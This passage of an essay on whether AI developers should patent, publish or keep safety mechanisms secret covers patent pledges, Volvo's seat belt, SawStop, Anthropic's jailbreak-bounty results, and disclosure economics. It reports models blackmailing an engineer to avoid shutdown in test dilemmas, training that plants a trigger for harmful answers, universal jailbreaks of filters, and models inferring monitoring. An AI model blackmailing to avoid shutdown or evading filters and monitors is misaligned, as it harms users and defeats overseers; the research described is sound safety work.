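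The other uncertainty is how long the pledge lasts. The UK High Court considered a similar question in *Moderna v. Pfizer and BioNTech*, the first judgment to analyze how to interpret and enforce a patent pledge. In October 2020 Moderna pledged not to enforce its COVID-19 patents against other vaccine makers "while the pandemic continues". In March 2022 it said it would keep this promise only for 92 low- and middle-income countries, and it later sued Pfizer and BioNTech. In July 2024 the court held that the pledge gave them no defense for what they did after March 2022, even though the World Health Organization did not end the global health emergency until May 2023.

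Moderna's pledge named an event that would end it. OpenAI's has no end date and no promise of permanence, so OpenAI could more easily argue that it can withdraw the pledge for the future. Withdrawing it retroactively would be harder. In the United States a defendant can rely on equitable estoppel, which stops a patent owner from suing someone it has misled into believing it would not. The defendant has to show that she relied on the owner's conduct and would be harmed by the change, so a researcher who read and saved the pledge before starting work is better placed than one who finds it after getting a lawyer's letter. A commenter on Crouch's article wrote that the promise might not bind a company that acquired OpenAI or bought its patents in a bankruptcy.

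An ordinary software license can give researchers firmer rights. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that sort text according to a safety policy the user writes, under the Apache 2.0 license. The license permits use of any of the contributor's patents that the released software would otherwise infringe. This permission ends if the user brings a patent suit over the software, but it has no exception for harm. A tester who takes gpt-oss-safeguard apart and publishes its failures is therefore safer from patent claims than one who rebuilds OpenAI's tool for personal information.

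### Volvo's seat belt

The standard example of a company sharing a safety patent is Volvo, which let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt design without paying. Nils Bohlin, an engineer who had worked on ejector seats at Saab, joined Volvo in 1958 and designed a belt that holds the chest and hips with a single strap and fastens beside the hip with one hand. Two Americans, Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven, had already patented a three-point belt in 1955, but Bohlin's was easier to use and held the body better. Volvo began fitting it in 1959 and received a US patent in July 1962.

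This decision seems to have done less to make the belt universal than people often claim. American carmakers could have copied the belt free of charge for years, but most did not make shoulder belts standard until the US government required them in the front seats of new cars from January 1968. Even then, many fitted separate lap and shoulder belts, which the rule allowed, until the government required a combined belt for 1974 models. Drivers were also slow to use belts. Only about 14% of Americans wore one in 1983, and the figure rose sharply after states began to make it compulsory in 1984.

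The free license probably did more good once the federal rule existed. Volvo's US patent ran until July 1979, so without the free license Volvo could have charged competitors for the best design, or refused to let them use it, for the first eleven years of the rule. Volvo also shared its measurements, which were much harder for competitors to dismiss than an advertisement. In 1967 Bohlin published a study of about 28,000 accidents in Sweden, in which nobody wearing the belt had died at speeds below roughly 60 miles per hour.

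### SawStop's brake

Steve Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented a brake for table saws in 1999. The saw runs a small electrical signal through its blade. Skin conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so the signal changes when a finger touches the blade, and a spring then drives a block of aluminum into the teeth. The blade stops within about five milliseconds, leaving a nick instead of a possible amputation. The owner has to replace the brake, and usually the blade, after it fires.

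Gass applied for patents, founded SawStop with colleagues and offered licenses to the big toolmakers. By his account, Ryobi came closest to taking one. In 2002 it accepted terms with no upfront fee and a royalty of 3% of the wholesale price, rising to 8% if most of the industry took a license, but it never completed the contract. SawStop started selling its own saws in 2004. It later sued the other manufacturers, alleging that they had agreed among themselves to refuse the technology. An appeals court revived part of the suit in 2015, but SawStop did not win it.

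In 2003 Gass and his colleagues had also asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to make such a system mandatory. In 2017 the commission formally proposed a rule requiring the saw to limit the cut to 3.5 millimeters when a probe standing in for a finger touched the blade. It estimated that the blades had sent about 30,800 people to emergency rooms in 2015.

Meanwhile Bosch had built a competing saw that detected contact electrically but used a gas cartridge to push the blade below the table without damaging it. SawStop complained to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe US patents. In January 2017 the commission barred the Bosch saw from the United States, a few months before the safety agency proposed its rule. Opponents could then argue, with some justification, that the rule would give SawStop a monopoly.

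At a hearing in February 2024, SawStop's chief executive, Matt Howard, offered to dedicate one important patent to the public as soon as a rule took effect. The patent would otherwise last until 2033. The Power Tool Institute, which represents other manufacturers, objected that SawStop held many more patents. In 2025 the agency withdrew its proposal, more than two decades after the original petition.

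Patents were only one of the obstacles. On a saw with a wholesale price of $200, a 3% royalty is $6 and an 8% royalty is $16, probably less than the cost of the added parts and the redesign. The toolmakers could have afforded the license they turned down in the early years. They also worried about saws that stopped by mistake, and about lawsuits over models that lacked the brake. In 2010, a jury awarded $1.5 million to a man injured on a Ryobi saw without one. The order against Bosch is better evidence that patents kept a safety device from spreading, because a large company had built an alternative and had to stop selling it in the United States.

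### When a regulator wants to require a patented device

Regulators usually try to avoid this problem by specifying a result and leaving the design to the manufacturer. The US product safety agency must write its standards this way, except for rules on warnings and instructions. A limit of 3.5 millimeters, for example, doesn't specify a brake or a patented design. But this helps only if manufacturers can meet the limit without infringing a patent, and Bosch's saw infringed even though it moved the blade out of the way instead of braking it.

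Before requiring a safety method, an agency can also ask patent holders to promise access to their patents. SawStop made such an offer, but it covered only one patent, which is little help to a manufacturer that might need ten licenses. A useful promise would cover every patent needed to comply, including pending applications that are not yet public. Private standards bodies commonly ask their members for a similar commitment to license essential patents on fair and reasonable terms.

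In the early 1990s the oil company Unocal helped California's air regulator design cleaner gasoline and described its emissions research as nonproprietary, without mentioning that it had applied for a patent. Refiners rebuilt their plants to meet the state's new gasoline standard. In 1995 six of them sued to have Unocal's patent declared invalid. Unocal countersued for infringement, and in 1997 a jury set damages at 5.75 cents a gallon. The Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Unocal in 2003. When Chevron bought Unocal in 2005, the company agreed to stop enforcing the patents as part of a settlement.

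Congress has occasionally provided a stronger remedy. Under the Clean Air Act, if a company cannot meet certain pollution limits without a patented technology and cannot obtain it on reasonable terms, the attorney general can ask a court to order a license at a reasonable price. The product safety law has no such provision, so the agency in the SawStop case could not force a patent holder to grant a license.

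AI rules have also mostly specified results. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it, but does not prescribe a technique. Developers know several ways to mark content and to build filters, so a single patent owner is less likely to control compliance than with the saw. That would change if a regulator wrote one company's design into a rule, perhaps because it was the only one with published test results.

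### Patents or secrecy

A lack of lawsuits doesn't prove that patents are harmless. A small team may drop a project after reading a patent, or pay for a license in private, and neither would appear in a court record. Developers' incentives may also change. PatentVest argues that a developer that sells shares to the public will face pressure to earn money from patents it once held for defense. This applies less to Anthropic than to most companies. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, a company set up by Anthropic's founders would hold 50.1% of the general voting power after the offering, and a trust with no financial interest can generally choose a majority of the directors. Outside shareholders could complain about unused patents but could not force Anthropic to use them.

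Anthropic's statements to investors about its intellectual property fit a company that relies on secrecy. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes warnings that hackers, foreign governments and insiders, including people who apply for jobs under false identities, might take its models and other proprietary information. A patented invention is already public, so no one needs to steal it. Crouch makes the related point that OpenAI may give up little by being generous with its patents, because its most valuable methods are probably trade secrets.

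Developers have also withheld things that safety researchers wanted. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave no details of the model's architecture, training data or training method, citing both competition and safety. When it released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the raw text in which the model works through a problem, again partly for competitive reasons, although researchers would like to check that text for signs of deception. OpenAI has since applied for a patent on part of this arrangement, in which a second model writes the summary that users see. Outsiders can learn from the application how the raw text is hidden, but they still cannot read that text.

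Secrecy has therefore been a larger barrier than patents so far, though nobody can count the methods that companies have never mentioned. The moderation classifier allows the most direct comparison. OpenAI published the method and had no granted patent on it as of July 2026, so anyone was free to build a copy. But OpenAI kept the labeled examples from its traffic secret, and a copy trained without them would have been poor at detecting self-harm.

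## Does publishing a safety mechanism make it stronger or easier to defeat?

Publishing a safety mechanism can help other developers and attackers, and it also lets researchers look for mistakes in the mechanism. Some safety methods also help developers build more capable models, and published text can end up in the training data of later models. Publishing the general design of a filter carries very different risks from publishing a list of the requests it misses, so a developer usually has to decide separately whether to publish each detail.

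### Finding mistakes and spreading the method

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, draw lessons for AI from computer security, where most experts now distrust systems that rely on hiding how they work. One reason is the "many eyes" theory, which holds that flaws are easier to find when more people look for them.

Their main case study is anonymization. Companies and public bodies used to remove the names from census records, film-viewing histories and other personal data and then release them, believing this made people unidentifiable. Researchers matched some of the records to real people. Experts had already raised doubts, but according to Hall and colleagues, organizations changed their behavior only after seeing working attacks. The research also led to differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much a published statistic can reveal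 about any one person. Openness eventually led to a better method, but nobody could withdraw the data already released.

Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only when people study it and its developers fix bugs promptly. A filter that outsiders cannot run will probably get less scrutiny than a widely used encryption program.

Competitors can also adopt a published method, and AI developers do read each other's safety papers. *Constitutional Classifiers* cites OpenAI's paper on its moderation classifier as earlier work on data quality and synthetic training examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares Anthropic's two-stage filter with one OpenAI had described, in which a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology. Anthropic's first stage checks for attacks instead. This doesn't show that either company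 took the idea from the other, but Anthropic could make the comparison only because OpenAI had published its design.

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to governments. If the United States invented a better way to detect deceptive answers and classified it, rival governments would carry on with less safe systems, and the risk that one of them loses control of its AI would stay the same. If the US published the method, its rivals' systems would become safer too. The argument assumes that the rivals would use the method, which is more likely if it costs them little. A developer that publishes a way to run its filter cheaply may therefore do more for other companies' users than one that publishes a stronger but expensive filter.

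Academic groups can also take a published method in directions its inventors had no reason to explore. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles and then trains on the revisions. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reuses this procedure to compare four constitutions of its own, which a company selling an assistant would probably not have done. One constitution follows Kant's ethics, and another follows Aristotle's account of the values suited to an inherently subordinate agent.

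### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. Kerckhoffs's principle, as people now usually state it, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later turned this into the working assumption that the enemy knows the system.

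AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic, follows the principle. Anyone can read its full design. The user's secret is a key of at least 128 bits, so there are at least 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, far too many to try. If a key leaks, the user picks another at random and is as safe as before.

Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can add some protection, because an attacker has to work out how the system functions before looking for a flaw. They object to secrecy as the main defense because it gives designers a false sense of security.

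A safety filter also has secrets, such as its weights, its training data and the score at which it blocks a request, but none of them protects it the way a key protects a cipher. An attacker doesn't need the weights, because she can send requests and see which ones get through. She learns a little from each response about the boundary between what the filter blocks and what it allows, whereas AES reveals practically nothing about the key even to someone who can have texts of her choice encrypted.

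Replacing the secrets may not help much either. A developer can retrain a filter to get new weights, but filters that learn from the same examples may miss the same attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives some evidence of this. On conversations from attempted attacks, two separate classifiers of different sizes agreed with each other more closely than the larger one agreed with a probe that read the model's internal signals. All three had learned from much the same data, so adding a different kind of detector seems to protect more than adding a second detector of the same kind.

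Kerckhoffs's principle therefore applies to AI as a rule for testing. A developer should test a filter against people who know its design, because designs leak and attackers can work out a good deal by trial and error. The developer can do this by briefing testers in confidence, without publishing anything. But a filter that passes has no key to change when somebody later finds a gap, so its developer has to watch for accounts that keep triggering the filter, suspend them, and repair the gap quickly.

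Hall and colleagues identify two further differences between AI and conventional security. A cipher's design is separate from the messages it protects, but an AI system's behavior depends on its training data, so publishing everything that determines the behavior could expose private information. Developers also train AI systems to score well on some measure, and people who know the measure can game it. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful simply because its full workings are public.

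### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published two detailed papers on filters that stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The papers cover several versions of the system, and the best-known figures come from different versions.

In every version, the classifiers learn from examples that a language model writes to fit a constitution, here a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The 2025 paper includes a sample constitution for chemical weapons, the formula for training the output classifier, and tips that other developers might miss, such as removing accidental refusals from the synthetic data. The 2026 paper gives the proportions in which the final system combines its two scores (55% probe, 45% classifier). Anthropic kept the weights and the training data, and the team wrote in a footnote to the first paper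 that it chose to "omit certain details to preserve system security." An engineer elsewhere could use these papers to build a filter of the same kind, but not a copy of Anthropic's.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first version, a prototype, and about 183 took an active part over two months. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets a model to answer nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Anthropic estimates that they spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why summaries usually say "over 3,000." None of the 113 reports they submitted described a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

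Anthropic had told the testers how the system was built, so the prototype passed a test in the spirit of Kerckhoffs. But it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on the company's website. Hardly anyone would use a product that refused so often, and it is much easier to stop attacks with a filter that blocks nearly half of ordinary requests.

The 0.38-point rise in refusals was measured on an updated version, which used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's main results for this version came from about 10,000 automatically generated attack prompts instead of from people trying to break it. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The rise in refusals was not statistically significant in the sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic had also tuned the blocking thresholds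 to catch as many attacks as possible from its own collection, so 4.4% may be a little too low. Neither version had been shown both to withstand 3,000 hours of human attack and to raise refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

In February 2025, days after the first paper came out, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model guarded by its classifiers. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers held for five days. By the end of the seventh day, four participants had obtained answers to all eight, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

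Publication doesn't clearly explain this, because the prototype's testers also knew the design. Participants in the demonstration also had an automatic grader that immediately showed how well each attempt had worked, which a real attacker wouldn't have, and the filter they faced was probably less strict. To measure the effect of publication, a developer could give the paper to half of its testers, withhold it from the other half, and compare how long each group took. Neither paper reports such an experiment.

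*Constitutional Classifiers++* followed in January 2026 and compared four systems. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals in ordinary traffic | Computing cost (old system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
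| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The large cost saving matters for adoption, since few companies would pay a quarter more to run their models. The gain in robustness is less certain. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final system is probably more robust than the old one, but one vulnerability is too little data to estimate by how much.

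Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. They had not found one for the two-stage system either, but according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty program did find one, after substantial effort and with automated tools. That is a reason to be cautious about the result for the final system.

Anthropic announced that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87% with the new system, from 0.38% in the first paper to 0.05%. But 0.38% was the increase in all refusals, including the model's own, whereas 0.05% is the share of requests that the new filter flagged. Compared with the 0.073% that the second paper reports for the previous generation, the fall is about 32%. Readers can work this out only because Anthropic published both papers in detail.

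The people who found the weaknesses in these filters were mostly testers whom Anthropic had invited or paid, and they needed access to the running system more than they needed a paper. Publication helped other developers more than it helped these testers, but it can also leave those developers exposed. Anthropic described the old filter's weaknesses in the same paper that introduced its replacement. That was sensible for Anthropic's own users, but a company that had built a filter from the first paper would have learned of the weaknesses at the same time as attackers.

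### A training method published with its failures

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to improve its models' behavior in fictional ethical dilemmas, such as one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. The team experimented mainly on models trained on text collected before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so these models could not have read about them.

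Training a model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which an AI assistant behaved well cut misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained the values behind its choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1%.

The team then tried conversations in which the user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the transcripts of similar dilemmas. But without the last of six steps in preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, misbehavior was 19% instead of about 1%. A competitor who had heard only that Anthropic trains its models to give ethical advice could therefore have copied the idea and gained almost nothing.

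Kutasov and colleagues also report that training a model on dilemmas like those in the test improved its score but not its results in separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly in this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Another developer could easily make the same mistake without realizing it, and would then have a reassuring score for a model that was hardly safer. A company that competes on safety has some reason to keep this kind of knowledge to itself.

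Because the method was public, other researchers could try it under harsher conditions. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) applied similar training to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons for the rules, another said they applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from a commitment to American interests. The choice of constitution made little difference.

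Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests that contained a particular trigger. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%. The models with a constitution had reached 60% by then and roughly caught up after 120 steps.

This doesn't refute *Teaching Claude Why*, because Khursheed and colleagues used a small model, and national interest is an odd reason for a model to be honest or avoid harm. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived later training, but that training was not designed to reward misbehavior. Khursheed's experiment still shows other developers a limit of this kind of training that they can easily check, since anyone can download the model. The experiment was not fully independent, because one of its three authors works at Anthropic.

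### Methods that also make AI more capable

In a January 2016 email reproduced by Willison (2024), a few weeks after OpenAI launched, co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued that the organization should eventually become less open. He wrote that if there were a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump to far more powerful AI, and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build unsafe AI. He thought that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science." For the short term, he still favored sharing everything because it helped with recruitment.

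Sutskever's concern was with the science of building AI. His premise supports the opposite conclusion for safety mechanisms. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing the extra knowledge safety requires makes it easier. This would not stop a developer who doesn't care about safety, but it would help one who does and is in a hurry.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness about science and source code could tighten a race to build advanced AI. A developer whose lead shrinks from a year to a month can no longer spend six months on safety and still finish first. He thought openness about safety measures, by contrast, was plausibly good for both present and future generations.

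But many methods belong to both categories. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, give the example of RLHF, which began as a safety technique and also made models more helpful. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* says at one point that alignment methods give no competitive advantage, but it also acknowledges that RLHF improves both alignment and capability. For such methods, it suggests removing the details that matter for capability, even if this makes the work harder to reproduce. That may be hard in practice. In *Teaching Claude Why*, for example, the rewriting step accounts for nearly all of the benefit, and a developer could use it to improve answers on any subject.

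Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, worry about research that advances capabilities more than it advances safety. They suggest sharing some dual-use findings only with groups that work on reducing AI risks, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. They also describe a "dangerous valley", in which a safety method makes a system safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. This applies even to a filter, which does not make the model behind it more capable, because a cheap published filter might lead a cautious company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

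Companies published on RLHF and related methods despite these concerns. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, was about better ways to use human feedback, which is also among the most commercially useful kinds of safety research. Another 19 were about interpretability, which means working out what the numbers inside a model represent, and 10 were about robustness to unusual inputs. The count doesn't show how much research the companies withheld. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish, but they think some robustness work is safer unpublished because it could teach attackers how to defeat a defense.

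### Published text as training data

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text about AI in a language model's training data affects how the model behaves. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the team removed most documents about AI and about hostile artificial beings in fiction, which made up about 9% of the main training data. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories. AI systems behaved badly in the documents given to one model and well in those given to the other.

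The team then gave each model thousands of scenarios, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first group of scenarios but not the second.

| Text about AI in the training data | Unacceptable choices, first group | Unacceptable choices, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
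| Ordinary amount plus bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary amount plus good examples | 9% | 6% |

Writing about AI evidently affects how models behave, at least small models answering two-option questions. But the results are weak evidence that safety researchers should not publish their papers. The team removed nearly everything about AI, including science fiction about evil robots, so the improvement in the second row may have little to do with research papers. Adding bad examples did modest harm in the first group and none in the second.

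Developers also train models further before release, to make them helpful and safe. After this stage, the model with the bad examples did better than the one with ordinary text, possibly because bad behavior that a model has already learned to represent is easier to train away. But when the team added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training, some of those models stayed worse.

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removal, and the effect lasted through further training. After that training, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained with ordinary text. A developer worried about the effect of safety papers can therefore add good examples to its own training data without asking others to stop publishing.

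Tice and colleagues see a stronger case for keeping some material out of training data. They suggest that detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning might help a model infer when someone is watching, though they did not test this. If they are right, each developer can remove such documents from its own data, but a careless one may not. The team itself released its models, test scenarios and about 11 billion tokens of synthetic text, including the stories of AI behaving badly.

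### Which details to publish

Publishing general designs, training recipes and accounts of failed attempts is probably the most useful. They save other developers months of work, and a recipe is much more useful if it includes the steps it fails without. They help attackers comparatively little. The best evidence is that the testers of Anthropic's prototype knew its architecture and still failed to defeat it, although the filter was unusually strict. Figures for cost and refusals are also worth publishing, because other companies need them to decide whether a method is practical, and they are almost useless to an attacker.

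Publishing an attack that still works carries the most risk. Computer security handles such attacks through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. Hall and colleagues think AI needs something similar but expect it to be more complicated, partly because it is often unclear whom a flaw affects. If a model can be made to repeat its training data, for instance, the finder might need to tell the people whose data it is as well as the developer. A developer that has published a filter's design should also privately warn the companies that use it before describing its weaknesses, because otherwise those companies would be the easiest to attack.

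The case for releasing a filter's weights depends on what the filter is for. An attacker who has the weights can practice evading the filter on her own computer as often as she likes, without the risk of having her account suspended. This is probably acceptable for a hate speech filter, since an occasional miss does limited harm and thousands of small websites get a tool they could not have built. But a single miss could be very harmful if the filter is meant to block help with weapons. The companies with the most dangerous models can also generally afford to train their own filters, so a published recipe is nearly as useful to them as the weights.

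## How much should a safety result that outsiders cannot check change your mind?

A developer that keeps a safety mechanism secret often still publishes figures on how well it works. A reader who cannot check such a figure can ask how many times more likely the report would be if the system were safe than if it were not. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the report should not change the reader's mind.

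### A worked example

Suppose a reader is 70% sure that an AI system meets some safety standard. Systems that meet the standard pass a certain test 95% of the time, and systems that don't meet it pass 20% of the time. The developer chose the test in advance, runs it once and publishes the result, and outsiders can check all of this.

Of 1,000 such systems, 700 would be safe and 300 unsafe. On average, 665 of the safe ones would pass (95% of 700), and so would 60 of the unsafe ones (20% of 300). Of the 725 systems that pass, 665 are safe, or about 92%. In odds, multiplying 7 to 3 by the likelihood ratio, 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75, gives about 11 to 1. If the system had failed, the reader's confidence that it was safe should have dropped to about 13%, because 35 safe systems and 240 unsafe ones fail.

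Suppose instead that the developer runs five independent tests of this kind and publishes one pass without mentioning the other four results. An unsafe system has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of failing all five, so the developer gets at least one pass to publish 67% of the time. With a safe system, the developer practically always gets one. The same report would therefore come from 700 safe systems and about 202 unsafe ones, which makes the chance of safety about 78%.

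| How the reported pass came about | Chance of the report if safe | Chance if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, fixed in advance | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 92% |
| The developer picked a pass from five tests | Almost 100% | 67% | 1.49 | 78% |
| The developer would have reported success whatever happened | 100% | 100% | 1 | 70% |

The last estimate is 70% because a report that would have appeared whether or not the system was safe is evidence of neither safety nor danger. The reader keeps whatever reasons she had for the 70%, and the closed result, even if true, gives her no reason to change her estimate.

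The example assumes the tests are independent, so an unsafe system that fails one still has a 20% chance of passing the next. Real tests of one model overlap. If all five used the same questions and gave the same result, the developer would gain nothing by choosing among them, and the reader could go back to 92%.

The four missing results could matter a great deal, because the developer could announce a pass whether four of the five results were passes or only one was. If the developer had published all five, four passes and one failure should make the reader nearly 99% sure that the system is safe. One pass and four failures would leave a chance of about one in 6,000 that it is safe.

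Secrecy can also hide how hard the test is. If unsafe systems passed it 80% of the time instead of 20%, a pass would raise the 70% only to about 73%, even with no selection. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses a related worry, "safetywashing", in which a company looks safe by satisfying measures that do little for safety. A developer could address part of this doubt without publishing its questions by training some models to be unsafe, running the test on them, and reporting how many passed.

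### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that an informed party can convey some information this way to someone whose interests differ from its own, but only coarsely. In effect, the sender divides the range of possible facts into a few intervals and reports which one contains the truth.

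Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and a regulator sets the strictness of its safeguards on the same scale. The regulator wants strictness to match danger, but the developer wants it 10 points lower. If the regulator believed exact numbers, a developer whose model scored 60 would report 50. The regulator would learn to add 10, the developer would then report 40, and soon the regulator could no longer tell from an exact number how dangerous the model was.

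But the developer can credibly report whether the danger is above or below 70. If the regulator initially considers every level equally likely, its best responses are a strictness of 85 for "above" and 35 for "below". A developer whose model is at exactly 70 wants a strictness of 60, halfway between the two, so it has no preference. One with a more dangerous model prefers 85 and one with a less dangerous model prefers 35, so neither gains by lying. This assumes that each side minds safeguards that are too strict as much as safeguards that are too loose by the same amount. The developer could not credibly report anything more precise, and if it wanted safeguards 25 or more points looser than the regulator did, it could convey nothing.

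MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* describes two extremes. When the sender and receiver have the same interests, the sender can reveal everything, and when their interests are directly opposed, talk is worthless. An engineer who warns a colleague about a bug is close to the first extreme. A company that wants every customer to think its model is safe, whether or not it is, is close to the second, and its unverifiable assurances belong in the last row of the table. Most developers are probably somewhere in between, since a disaster would hurt them too.

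### Why silence can look bad

The situation changes if the seller can prove what it says. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box, but cannot lie about the number on the label because buyers can count them. If a box has no label, buyers should conclude that it is empty, since a seller with three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". A label reading "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. The seller therefore might as well print the true number.

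Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal facts but not misstate them. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume that anything he withholds is very unfavorable, so he does best by disclosing everything. By the same reasoning, the AI developer with the best test results would publish them, the next best would publish to avoid being mistaken for a worse one, and so on down to the worst. Readers could then treat a missing result as a bad one, and developers would disclose without a law requiring it.

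The argument depends on assumptions that often fail for AI safety tests. Milgrom notes that his buyer can detect concealment, as if she could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He mentions but doesn't explore the case in which she can't tell how many facts the salesman has. In another version of his model, the buyer can take in only a few facts, and the salesman shows her the most favorable ones. She can allow for this because she knows how many facts there are, just as the reader in the example could work out 78% because she knew there were five tests. Readers of a system card usually can't make this correction because they don't know how many tests the developer ran.

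The seller also has to know the quality of its own product. A developer that never tested for some danger has nothing to disclose. If such developers are common, one that tested and got a bad result can keep quiet and pass for one of them.

Grossman's seller can also disclose without side effects, whereas publishing a safety test may help an attacker or spoil the test for future models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) therefore suggests letting developers request redactions of sensitive material from outside reviews. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that rivals might speed up if a company revealed that it was putting far more computing power into AI research. But the same paper also says developers will probably be reluctant to publish stress tests that reveal weak safeguards. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company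 is withholding a result to avoid these harms or to hide weak safeguards.

When a developer might have an innocent reason to withhold a result, its silence is weaker evidence that its system is unsafe, but it is still evidence. Suppose developers of safe systems withhold a certain result 60% of the time, for security reasons, and developers of unsafe systems withhold it 90% of the time. A reader who was 70% confident that a system was safe should then drop to about 61% when the result is withheld (odds of 7:3 become 4.2:2.7). The drop should be larger when security does not plausibly explain the omission. For example, security is a good reason to withhold the questions in a test about biological weapons, but a much weaker reason to withhold how many versions of the test the company ran.

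Readers may also not be skeptical enough. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, one player chose whether to reveal private information to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the uninformed players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and the informed players, on average, accurately predicted this lack of suspicion. Sellers so often fail to disclose voluntarily that Dranove and Jin (2010) devote much of their review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, to explaining why.

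### Twenty-seven versions of one model

Selective reporting is hard to document because the evidence is in the unreported results. The best-known case in AI involves a popularity ranking, but a company could select safety results in the same way.

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. A model with a 50-point lead over its opponent would win about 57% of the votes between them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To identify unreleased models with made-up names, they collected about 5,800 more contests and asked each model who had trained it.

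*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some companies had tested many versions of a model in private and had not had to publish the scores. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. The paper found no private versions from academic laboratories. According to its conference abstract, the company with 27 private versions then made one model public, which ranked second.

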